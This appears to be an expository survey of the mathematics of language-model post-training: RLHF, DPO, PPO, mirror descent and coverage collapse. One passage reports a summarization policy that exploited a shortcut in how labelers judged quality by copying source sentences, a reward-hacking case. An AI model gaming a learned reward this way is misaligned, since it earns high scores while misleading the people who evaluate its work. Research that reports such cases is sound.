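# Rediscovery and relabeling of classical optimization methods in language-model post-training

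## What does post-training optimize, and what counts as a rediscovery?

Post-training is the further training of a language model after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A pretrained model is knowledgeable and fluent, but it only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the name and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers produce this change using demonstrations, preferences and rewards, and they use the same tools to make models safer, more truthful and better at mathematics.

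Since 2022, researchers have published many post-training methods, most with their own name and acronym. Much of the mathematics comes from earlier work in reinforcement learning, online learning and statistics, in some cases from decades before large language models. Some of the new methods are identical to old ones, while others only loosely resemble them. To tell these cases apart, we need a clear statement of what post-training optimizes and terms for how closely two methods agree.

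### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning studies agents that choose actions and receive rewards. Its word for a rule of choice is *policy*: a probability distribution over actions, given a situation. A language model fits this description if the prompt $x$ is the situation and the whole response $y$ is the action. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is a product over its tokens:

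$$\pi(y|x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

This setting is simpler than most of reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the response normally doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and that a single reward covers the entire response. The model has no chain of states to plan through unless it is an agent working over many turns.

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that usually comes from either an automatic checker or a *reward model*. For a mathematics or programming problem, a checker can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. No such program exists for a request such as "write a kind reply", so developers train a reward model on human judgments instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found in early experiments that people struggle to give consistent scores, and asked labelers to pick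 the best of four texts instead. Even then, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Later work mostly uses *preference pairs*, which are two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that produces one number. It learns from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

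In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined these pieces into what became the standard sequence, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on labelers' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, without human labels, to raise the reward model's scores for new outputs. For this last step they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

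A learned reward only approximates what the developers want. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on one dataset and 84% on the other. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Training raised the reward, but the policy had learned to exploit a shortcut in how labelers judged the summaries.

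### The KL-regularized objective

For this reason the reinforcement-learning step usually maximizes something other than the bare reward. It keeps the policy close to a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after the demonstrations:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. In words: the expected reward of the policy's own responses, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved. That measure is the KL divergence,

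$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters. With the trained policy first, the average runs over the responses that this policy produces, so the penalty is heavy when the policy favors something that the reference policy makes very rare.

The coefficient $\beta$ weights the distance penalty against the reward, so a large $\beta$ holds the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Ziegler and colleagues, who took the idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, used the penalty to preserve variety in the outputs, to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Their runs with the same $\beta$ could end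 at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance.

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its objective value is 0.5. At $\beta=1$, a policy that always gives C, the best response, has a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$, so its objective value is about −0.30, which is worse than not training at all. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty shrinks to 0.23 and always giving C scores about 1.77. (The two policies tie at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.65.) The best policy at $\beta=1$ is a compromise that shifts some probability toward B and C. In general, the best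 policy is the *tilted policy*, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

Many recent recipes with checkable rewards drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the GLM-5 team removed the term to speed up improvement and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. This limits some of the correspondences between new and old methods, because any argument that relies on the tilted policy requires a positive $\beta$.

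### How the names multiplied

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models. Others used it for summarization and question answering, and InstructGPT followed in March 2022. Language-model post-training still had few algorithms when OpenAI launched ChatGPT late that year. OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection.

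In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy on preference pairs with a single classification-style loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Methods of this kind are now called direct alignment algorithms. According to Lambert, no influential model used DPO until late 2023, when the makers of Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 found that it needed a lower learning rate.

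Variants of DPO followed, which Lambert calls "never-ending" through 2024. By May of that year they were standard background. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about moving models into new languages, introduces DPO in the same paragraph as IPO, which does not presuppose a reward model, and KTO, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on single responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the variants into a four-branch taxonomy. Names, whether shared or different, are poor evidence of whether two methods are the same. The survey covers two unrelated methods called GRPO, one of which protects the worst-served group of annotators. CPO stands for "contrastive preference optimization" in the reference list of *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) and "constrained preference optimization" in a paper from the same year.

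The better-known GRPO, group relative policy optimization, appeared in 2024 in DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. It samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the rest of its group, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. In the fall of 2024 the Tülu 3 team, Lambert among them, coined "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on checkable answers, and in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model made the combination of GRPO and verifiable rewards famous. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid expansion after that, with changes to how responses are sampled and how rewards become updates, and extensions to agents that use tools.

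### Four grades of correspondence

When someone says that one of these methods "is just" an older one, the claim can mean at least four things.

The strongest relationship between two methods is *exact equivalence*, where their losses differ only by a constant. Their gradients are then the same everywhere, and so are their training runs if the data and settings match. In the three-response example, changing the rewards to 10, 11 and 12 would raise the objective by 10 for every policy, so the best policy would stay the same. Training on demonstrations is a less trivial case. Lambert shows that its usual loss differs from a KL divergence, with the data distribution first and the policy second, only by a quantity that does not depend on the policy, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

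Sometimes the equivalence holds only on average. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined a linear version of SPIN, a method that contrasts demonstrations with the model's own samples. The model's samples contribute the same gradient as giving every response a reward of 1. Since that reward favors no response over another, this contribution averages to zero, leaving exactly the gradient of ordinary training on demonstrations, though it still adds noise in any finite batch.

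One method is a *special case* of another if fixing some of the other's settings turns it into the first. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) shows this for two popular algorithms that practitioners had regarded as separate. The most visible difference between PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) is PPO's clipping rule, which takes effect only when the policy has moved away from the one that generated the data. If PPO takes a single step per batch, the policy has not moved yet, so the rule does nothing. With the other settings matched as well, the two programs produced identical models. PPO is still the more general method, and the settings that this restriction removes may be the ones people use it for.

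Two methods have a *shared optimum* when they aim at the same policy by different routes. This grade fits DPO and RLHF, and I think it causes most of the trouble. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this claim. The two procedures return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the best policy is within reach, and both optimizations run to completion. But the losses are different functions, and DPO learns from a fixed dataset while RLHF keeps sampling from the current policy. Real runs stop early, on finite data, with imperfect models. In the comparisons that Swamy and colleagues review, methods that sample during training have repeatedly beaten purely offline ones. These results don't contradict the theorem, since its assumptions fail in practice,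 but they do make "DPO is just RLHF" wrong as a prediction about trained models.

One can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a difference between methods that share an objective. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two share an objective only if the RLHF optimum gives preferred responses more probability than their rivals. They are right that it may not, because the optimum still favors the worse response if the reference policy makes the better one rare enough. But DPO has the same defect. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are plentiful, the DPO loss is lowest at the same skewed policy. The methods can diverge on small datasets. With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other, so training can overshoot the shared target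 by a wide margin.

The weakest grade, *resemblance*, covers methods that have similar terms or a similar idea but no common loss or optimum. SLiC-HF, a contemporary of DPO that Liu and colleagues describe, also raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. It stops widening the gap once it exceeds a fixed margin, uses no reference policy in its loss, and adds a term for imitating good responses. DPO measures the gap relative to the reference policy, and its gradient on each pair shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Because of these differences, results about one method do not carry over to the other.

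Much of the arguing over "X is just Y" comes from people using different grades of equivalence. Shen and colleagues place REINFORCE (a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992), PPO and GRPO in one family because all three maximize expected reward, and they leave out DPO because its loss has a different form. Rafailov and colleagues group DPO with RLHF because their optima coincide. Both groupings are correct, but the first family includes every method for raising expected reward, so membership in it is little help in judging whether a method is new.

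### Knowledge and credit

The grade of a correspondence depends only on the mathematics. Whether the later researchers knew the earlier work is a separate, historical question. Whether they credited it is another, which we can usually answer by checking the reference list.

Here, *rediscovery* means deriving a known result without evident knowledge of the earlier one. The word "evident" matters because a missing citation doesn't prove that the researchers had never seen the result. They may have considered it textbook material or left it out. *Relabeling* means presenting a known method or formula under a new name, with or without credit. It can be innocent, as when Lambert calls the optimum of the KL-regularized objective the "reward-tilted reference" and adds that an AI suggested the name and that he could not think of a better one.

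The same formula shows why the three questions need separate answers. Ziegler and colleagues wrote it down in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in the 2023 DPO paper with the words "following prior work" and four references. The mathematical match is exact, but this was not a rediscovery, because the later group knew of earlier derivations and credited them. That history doesn't settle whether what they did with the formula was new.

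## Where does the exponentiated-gradient update reappear?

The formula for the tilted policy is older than language models. In 1997 Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth studied learners that combine many inputs using a set of weights, make a prediction, see the right answer and adjust the weights before the next round. Gradient descent adjusts each weight by subtraction. Their *exponentiated gradient* update multiplies instead:

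$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. Kivinen and Warmuth proved that this update has much better loss bounds than gradient descent when only a few of many inputs matter.

Online-learning theorists call a special case *multiplicative weights*. In this case, each weight belongs to an "expert" and the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Then $g_i$ is the loss of expert $i$, and after each round the learner multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\cdot\text{loss}}$ and renormalizes.

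### Mirror descent with entropy

Both are instances of mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin introduced in 1983 and which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle put into its now usual form in 2003. Each step solves a small optimization problem:

$$x_{k+1}=\arg\min_x\Big\{\langle g_k,x\rangle+\frac1\eta D(x,x_k)\Big\}$$

The first term rewards moving against the gradient, and the second charges for distance from the current point. If $D$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the solution is ordinary gradient descent. The negative entropy $\sum_i x_i\log x_i$ generates a different distance, the KL divergence. To minimize over probability distributions with that distance, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the entries add up to one, and set the derivative to zero:

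$$g_{k,i}+\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{x_i}{x_{k,i}}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $x_i$ gives $x_{k,i}\,e^{-\eta g_{k,i}}$ times a constant that is the same for every entry and is determined by the constraint. This is the exponentiated-gradient update, so the correspondence is an exact equivalence.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each $\log x_i$ changes by $-\eta g_i$ plus a shared constant. A language model's *logits*, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, equal these logarithms up to a constant. In *Policy as Data*, Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026) describe logits as the coordinates in which entropy-based mirror descent takes its steps. The update changes the *logits* by a multiple of the gradient with respect to the *probabilities*, which is different from the gradient that backpropagation computes.

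### Solving the KL-regularized objective

For a single prompt, the expected reward $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$ is linear in the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y)$. Maximizing this reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is therefore one mirror-descent step from the reference policy with step size $\eta=1/\beta$. The sign in the exponent flips because the goal is to raise a reward rather than lower a loss.

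A direct derivation needs no calculus. Define the tilted policy and its partition function as

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Now substitute this expression into the objective. The terms with $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and for each prompt what remains is

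$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative for every other policy. So the tilted policy $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

In the three-response example, with $\beta=1$, the unnormalized weights are $0.6$, $0.3e\approx0.815$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.739$, which sum to $Z\approx2.154$. Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343 for A, B and C. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 with a KL penalty of 0.30, so the objective rises from 0.5 before training to $\log 2.154\approx0.77$.

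Suppose a developer takes two smaller steps of size 0.5 ($\beta=2$) and, after the first step, resets the reference to the resulting policy.

| Response | Reference | After one step of 0.5 | After a second step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.439 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.362 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.343 |

The two half-steps end where the single full step did, because $e^{r/2}\cdot e^{r/2}=e^{r}$ and the normalizing sums cancel. In general, if the rewards stay fixed, $t$ exact steps of size $\eta$ produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t\eta r}$, as would one exact step of size $t\eta$. Resetting the reference therefore has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. This equivalence fails if the rewards change between steps, for instance because a developer retrains the reward model.

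Standard RLHF training thus has as its target the policy that one large exponentiated-gradient step from the reference policy would produce. A language model has too many possible responses to evaluate $Z(x)$, so training approaches this target through many small changes to the network's parameters instead of computing the step directly. In the terms of the previous section, the tilted policy is exactly equivalent to the exponentiated-gradient update, but RLHF training has only a shared optimum with it.

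### The formula in reinforcement learning

The update appeared in reinforcement learning well before it reached language models. Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altun introduced relative entropy policy search in 2010. Their method improves a policy in rounds, each time capping the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over states and actions. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that each round is a mirror-descent step. Mirror descent penalizes the divergence instead of capping it, but this only changes the effective step size. Neu and his coauthors trace the link to a 2013 paper and note that others had since rediscovered it.

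In these problems an action also affects which states come next, so the exponent contains an advantage instead of an immediate reward:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\eta A(s,a)}$$

For a language model that gives one response and stops, the advantage is the reward minus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Renormalizing cancels that amount, so the formula reduces to the one above.

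Neu and colleagues derive the same closed form for trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), the 2015 predecessor of PPO. In general, TRPO only approximates mirror descent, because it ignores how a new policy changes the states that the agent visits. But its exact version is identical to MDP-E, a 2009 online-learning algorithm that already had strong guarantees, so exact TRPO converges to the optimal policy. TRPO's inventors had claimed only that each policy would be at least as good as the last, which doesn't rule out getting stuck. Recognizing the old method produced a theorem about the new one with little extra work, though the theorem covers an idealized version with exact updates and no neural network.

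A3C, a popular method from 2016, adds an entropy bonus but no penalty for leaving the current policy. The exact maximizer of its objective is therefore proportional to $e^{\eta A}$, with no factor for the previous policy. Neu and colleagues argue from the same analysis that this objective changes between iterations in a way that may prevent convergence. In their small grid-world experiment, an A3C-like method nevertheless performed about as well as a variant with a convergence guarantee. A method that kept both its reference policy and its step size fixed did clearly worse. It never found the best route at any step size they tried, while the others occasionally did.

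Another member of the family shows what separates these updates from plain gradient training. Consider a policy with one logit $z_y$ per response, and let $\bar r$ be its expected reward. The gradient that REINFORCE follows is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\mathbb{E}[r]=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

The exponentiated-gradient update changes the same logit by $\eta\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, up to a shared constant, without the factor $\pi(y)$. In the running example $\bar r=0.5$, so the exponentiated-gradient update raises C's logit by 1.5 and B's by 0.5, in units of the step size. REINFORCE raises both by 0.15, because C's larger advantage is cancelled by its lower probability. Sham Kakade's natural policy gradient, from 2001, measures the size of a step by how far it moves the policy's distribution rather than its parameters. When every response has its own logit, this removes the factor $\pi(y)$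 and makes the natural policy gradient identical to the exponentiated-gradient update. With a neural network, where responses share parameters, the match is only approximate.

Later theorists grouped these methods under the name *policy mirror descent*, and the connection is no longer obscure. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, present mirror descent with negative entropy, the exponentiated-gradient update by name, and its version for policies as background. They then use this background to motivate a change to PPO and GRPO. Optimizers often clip large gradients, and by analogy they clip the product of the advantage and the ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas PPO clips only the ratio. In all eight comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, their method reached a higher best accuracy than the matched PPO or GRPO run. Their convergence proof applies to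 mirror descent with clipped gradients, which is related but not identical to the algorithm they used in training.

### From policies to language models

The most explicit mirror-descent step in language-model training comes from work on conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, train a policy on judgments about which of two whole dialogues is better. Their update has two anchors, the fixed reference policy and the current policy $\pi_t$:

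$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y|x)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q_t(x,y)}$$

$Q_t$ estimates the probability that a conversation continuing with $y$ beats one from the current policy, minus a penalty for deviating from the reference. Without the fixed reference ($\beta=0$), the update is plain exponentiated gradient. At $\beta\eta=1$, the update is no longer anchored to the current policy, and its formula is that of the tilted policy. Because the opponent improves along with the policy, $Q_t$ changes at every step, so the steps can't be combined into one as they can with a fixed reward.

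Lang and colleagues prove that the update converges, but the neural-network version they train omits the KL term toward the previous policy to simplify computation. They reason that the penalty toward the fixed reference already provides stability, though they expect the omitted term would help. A model acting as judge preferred this version's dialogues to those of multi-turn RLHF about 57% of the time, but because the version lacks that term, the comparison is not evidence about the value of the mirror-descent step.

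The Kimi models of 2025 do keep the moving anchor. Kimi K1.5 and K2 use a squared loss that fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the current one to the reward minus a baseline, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Lambert counts K2 among the models trained without a reference policy, but this looks like a difference in terminology. The method uses no separate penalty or frozen reference model, yet its loss includes the current policy and keeps the new one near it.

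A third route came from biology. In evolutionary game theory, the *replicator equation* describes types whose shares of a population grow or shrink according to their fitness:

$$\dot p_i=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

It is the exponentiated-gradient update with infinitesimally small steps, since $p_i e^{\eta f_i}$, once renormalized, is approximately $p_i\,(1+\eta(f_i-\bar f))$ for small $\eta$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply this picture to GRPO. They sort responses into good and bad, write $p$ for the probability of a bad one, and take the average normalized advantage of each class as its fitness. They derive

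$$\dot p=-\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{good}}-f_{\text{bad}})$$

The replicator equation for two types has $p(1-p)$ where this formula has $p^2(1-p)^2$. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from converting logits into probabilities. The other comes from REINFORCE's weighting by probability, which the exponentiated gradient lacks, so the two updates are similar but not equivalent.

Their main conclusion still holds despite this mismatch, because the extra factor is never negative and so can change how fast $p$ moves but not its direction. If an automatic checker makes mistakes, the outcome depends on its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Bad responses die out when the difference is positive, with noise only slowing the process, and take over when it is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the predicted reversal at zero.

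The mismatch does matter for competition among *correct* answers. The exponentiated gradient preserves the relative proportions of two responses with equal rewards, because it multiplies both by the same number. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, however, the correct answer that was most likely at the start eventually crowds out the rest. Someone who took "GRPO is replicator dynamics" literally would miss this loss of variety.

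### Coverage collapse

The weighting by probability can do worse damage. Huang and colleagues measure a policy by its *response coverage*, the expected number of samples needed to see one optimal response, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{optimal responses}\,|\,x)}\right]$$

Lower coverage is better. A base model with a coverage of 6 on a prompt gives a best response about one time in six, so a user who draws a few dozen samples and keeps the one with the highest reward will almost certainly get a best response. Ideally, training on the same rewards would find that response about as easily.

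Their first theorem shows that REINFORCE can fail to do so. For any target error $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards no greater than 1 and a base coverage of at most 6. Every response has its own logit and the gradients are exact, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts causes the failure. The policy's coverage reaches $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt\varepsilon))$ during training, and the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, and stay there, is at least proportional to that coverage divided by the product of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the learning rate. Cutting the target error to a quarter doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the coverage. The expected reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward curve would see improvement and then a very long plateau.

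The best response can become less likely even as the average reward improves. Suppose that the base model gives the best response (reward 1) with probability 0.2 and a runner-up (reward 0.9) with probability 0.6, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over a hundred worthless responses (reward 0). The average reward is 0.74. REINFORCE raises the runner-up's logit in proportion to $0.6\times0.16=0.096$ and the best response's in proportion to only $0.2\times0.26=0.052$, because the model samples the runner-up more often. With small exact steps, the best response's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.12 before it recovers. A single exponentiated-gradient step of size 1 would instead raise it to 0.245. The theorem's construction makes this temporary drop exponentially large, and once the best response is that rare, its gradient is almost zero.

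The theorem holds for a KL penalty of any strength toward the base model, including zero. A strong penalty would protect coverage but keep the policy too close to the base model to reach the target reward. To get within $\varepsilon$, the coefficient $\beta$ must shrink roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. At that strength, the penalty has a strong corrective effect only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

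This worst case requires at least three levels of reward. If responses are simply scored right or wrong, as in much current training, the expected reward on a prompt equals the probability of a right answer, so small exact gradient steps that raise one cannot lower the other. This holds for each prompt separately, but training on many prompts with shared parameters can still raise the average reward while lowering it on some prompts.

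### Why resetting the reference helps

Huang and colleagues' remedy, which they call approximate policy mirror descent, is the sequence of small steps that looked redundant in the worked example. The method starts from the base model. Each step applies a *strong* penalty toward the current policy, trains until the policy is close to the resulting tilted policy, and makes the trained policy the new reference.

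With exact steps, resets change nothing because the formula reaches its target in one step, however distant. Gradient training approaches the target gradually, and its signal depends on what the policy currently samples. If the target is distant, the probability of the best response can fall close to zero during training. Under a strong penalty, the next target keeps each response's probability within a constant factor of its current value, so a good response can't become vanishingly rare within a single round. Resets let these small changes accumulate across rounds.

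If every round is exact, the shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\log\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$, and the probability of an optimal response never falls. For a base coverage of 6 and $\eta=1$, about 180 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.01. The central theorem shows that nearly the same rate holds when the rounds are approximate. If each round ends close enough to its target, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most $\log(2\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$. On most prompts (at least 79% for 100 rounds), the policy also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did, throughout training.

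In the theorem, "close enough" means a KL divergence from each target of at most $1/(64\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}T^2\log(eT))$, which is about $5\times10^{-8}$ for a base coverage of 6 and 100 rounds. This condition is demanding, but it is sufficient and may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues need further assumptions to show that particular algorithms can meet it efficiently. The table gives their bounds for four simplified methods, all with resets, omitting logarithms and factors for reward scale and model size.

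| Method | Gradient steps | Samples | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-style, no clipping | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$ | Softmax-linear policy, linear reward |
| PPO-style, with clipping | No bound | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$ | Finite set of policies that includes every target; some optimizer solves each round |
| Kimi-style squared loss | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | Softmax-linear policy, linear reward |
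| Squared loss on pairs | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$ | Softmax-linear policy, linear reward |

A *softmax-linear* policy computes each response's logit as a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. This resembles freezing a pretrained network and training a last layer that scores whole responses. The reward must be a weighted sum of the same features so that the policy can represent every tilted target exactly. Real post-training usually changes the whole network and generates responses token by token, and no proof yet covers that case. Under these assumptions, training with resets takes a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, while REINFORCE with a fixed reference takes an exponential number on the hard problem.

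The analysis also gives separate roles to PPO's KL penalty and clipping, which practitioners tend to treat as substitutes. The penalty keeps each round's optimization problem well behaved. Clipping limits how many samples a round needs when a few responses have very large probability ratios, but it does not replace the penalty in this analysis. Whether clipping alone could preserve coverage is an open question.

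Mirror descent policy optimization, an earlier method by Manan Tomar and colleagues, already took several gradient steps on a KL-regularized problem before moving the reference, and Huang and colleagues call it the closest relative of their unclipped algorithm. Practitioners had also found resets by experiment. DeepSeekMath reset its reference when it retrained the reward model, and DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL (a 2025 recipe for prolonged training) reset theirs periodically. ProRL's developers had noticed that the penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. The 2026 paper adds an explanation of why resets can matter, a proof that a fixed reference can fail even with perfect gradients, and bounds that count both samples and steps. I think it is the strongest case for taking such correspondences seriously, because comparing gradient training with the ideal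 path given by the exponentiated-gradient formula revealed a failure that was not visible from their shared optimum.

The paper's theory also favors a strong penalty toward a recent policy and enough gradient steps to nearly finish each round, whereas many recipes use a weak penalty or none and take one to four steps per batch. The paper supports its advice with proofs and a simulation of a small constructed problem, so the advice is still untested on a full-sized language model.

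## How much of direct preference optimization was already known?

RLHF training starts with a reward and looks for the tilted policy. DPO uses the same formula in reverse, starting with a policy and working out the reward that would make it optimal. Researchers in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning had studied both directions before 2023, so comparing DPO with their work can show which parts were already known.

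### Reward plus entropy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimal agent can always take the action with the highest expected total reward, however small its lead over the alternatives. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The bonus is the policy's entropy,

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

which is zero if the policy always takes the same action $a$ in situation (or *state*) $s$, and reaches its maximum of $\log N$ if all $N$ actions are equally likely. The agent maximizes reward plus $\beta$ times entropy, summed over time.

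If the agent acts many times, each action also affects the rewards it can collect later. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$ before choosing. With $s'$ as the next state, the solution is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

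$V$ is called the *soft* value function because the log of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, $V(s)$ approaches the largest $Q$-value and the policy becomes deterministic. For any positive $\beta$, the optimal policy is a softmax of the $Q$-values, the same function a language model uses to turn logits into token probabilities.

In the running example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. If we ignore the reference policy and set $\beta=1$, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The expected reward (1.58) and the entropy (0.83) add up to the soft value, $\log(1+e+e^2)\approx2.41$.

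These probabilities differ from those of the tilted policy (0.279, 0.379 and 0.343) only because the tilted policy starts from an uneven reference. For a uniform reference $u$ over $N$ responses, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|u)=\log N-\mathcal H(\pi)$, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy differ only by a constant and give equivalent objectives.

The translation also works the other way. Expanding the KL penalty toward any reference policy gives an entropy bonus plus the term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which we can count as part of the reward. In the example, the adjusted rewards are −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30, and their softmax is the tilted policy. So every theorem about entropy-regularized rewards also applies to KL-regularized ones, as long as the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

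### From control theory to inference

Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen developed a version of this mathematics for control problems in the mid-2000s. Suppose that each action leads to exactly one next state, and keep the reference policy explicit. If we write $z(s)=e^{V(s)/\beta}$, the equation for the soft value becomes

$$z(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\,z(s')$$

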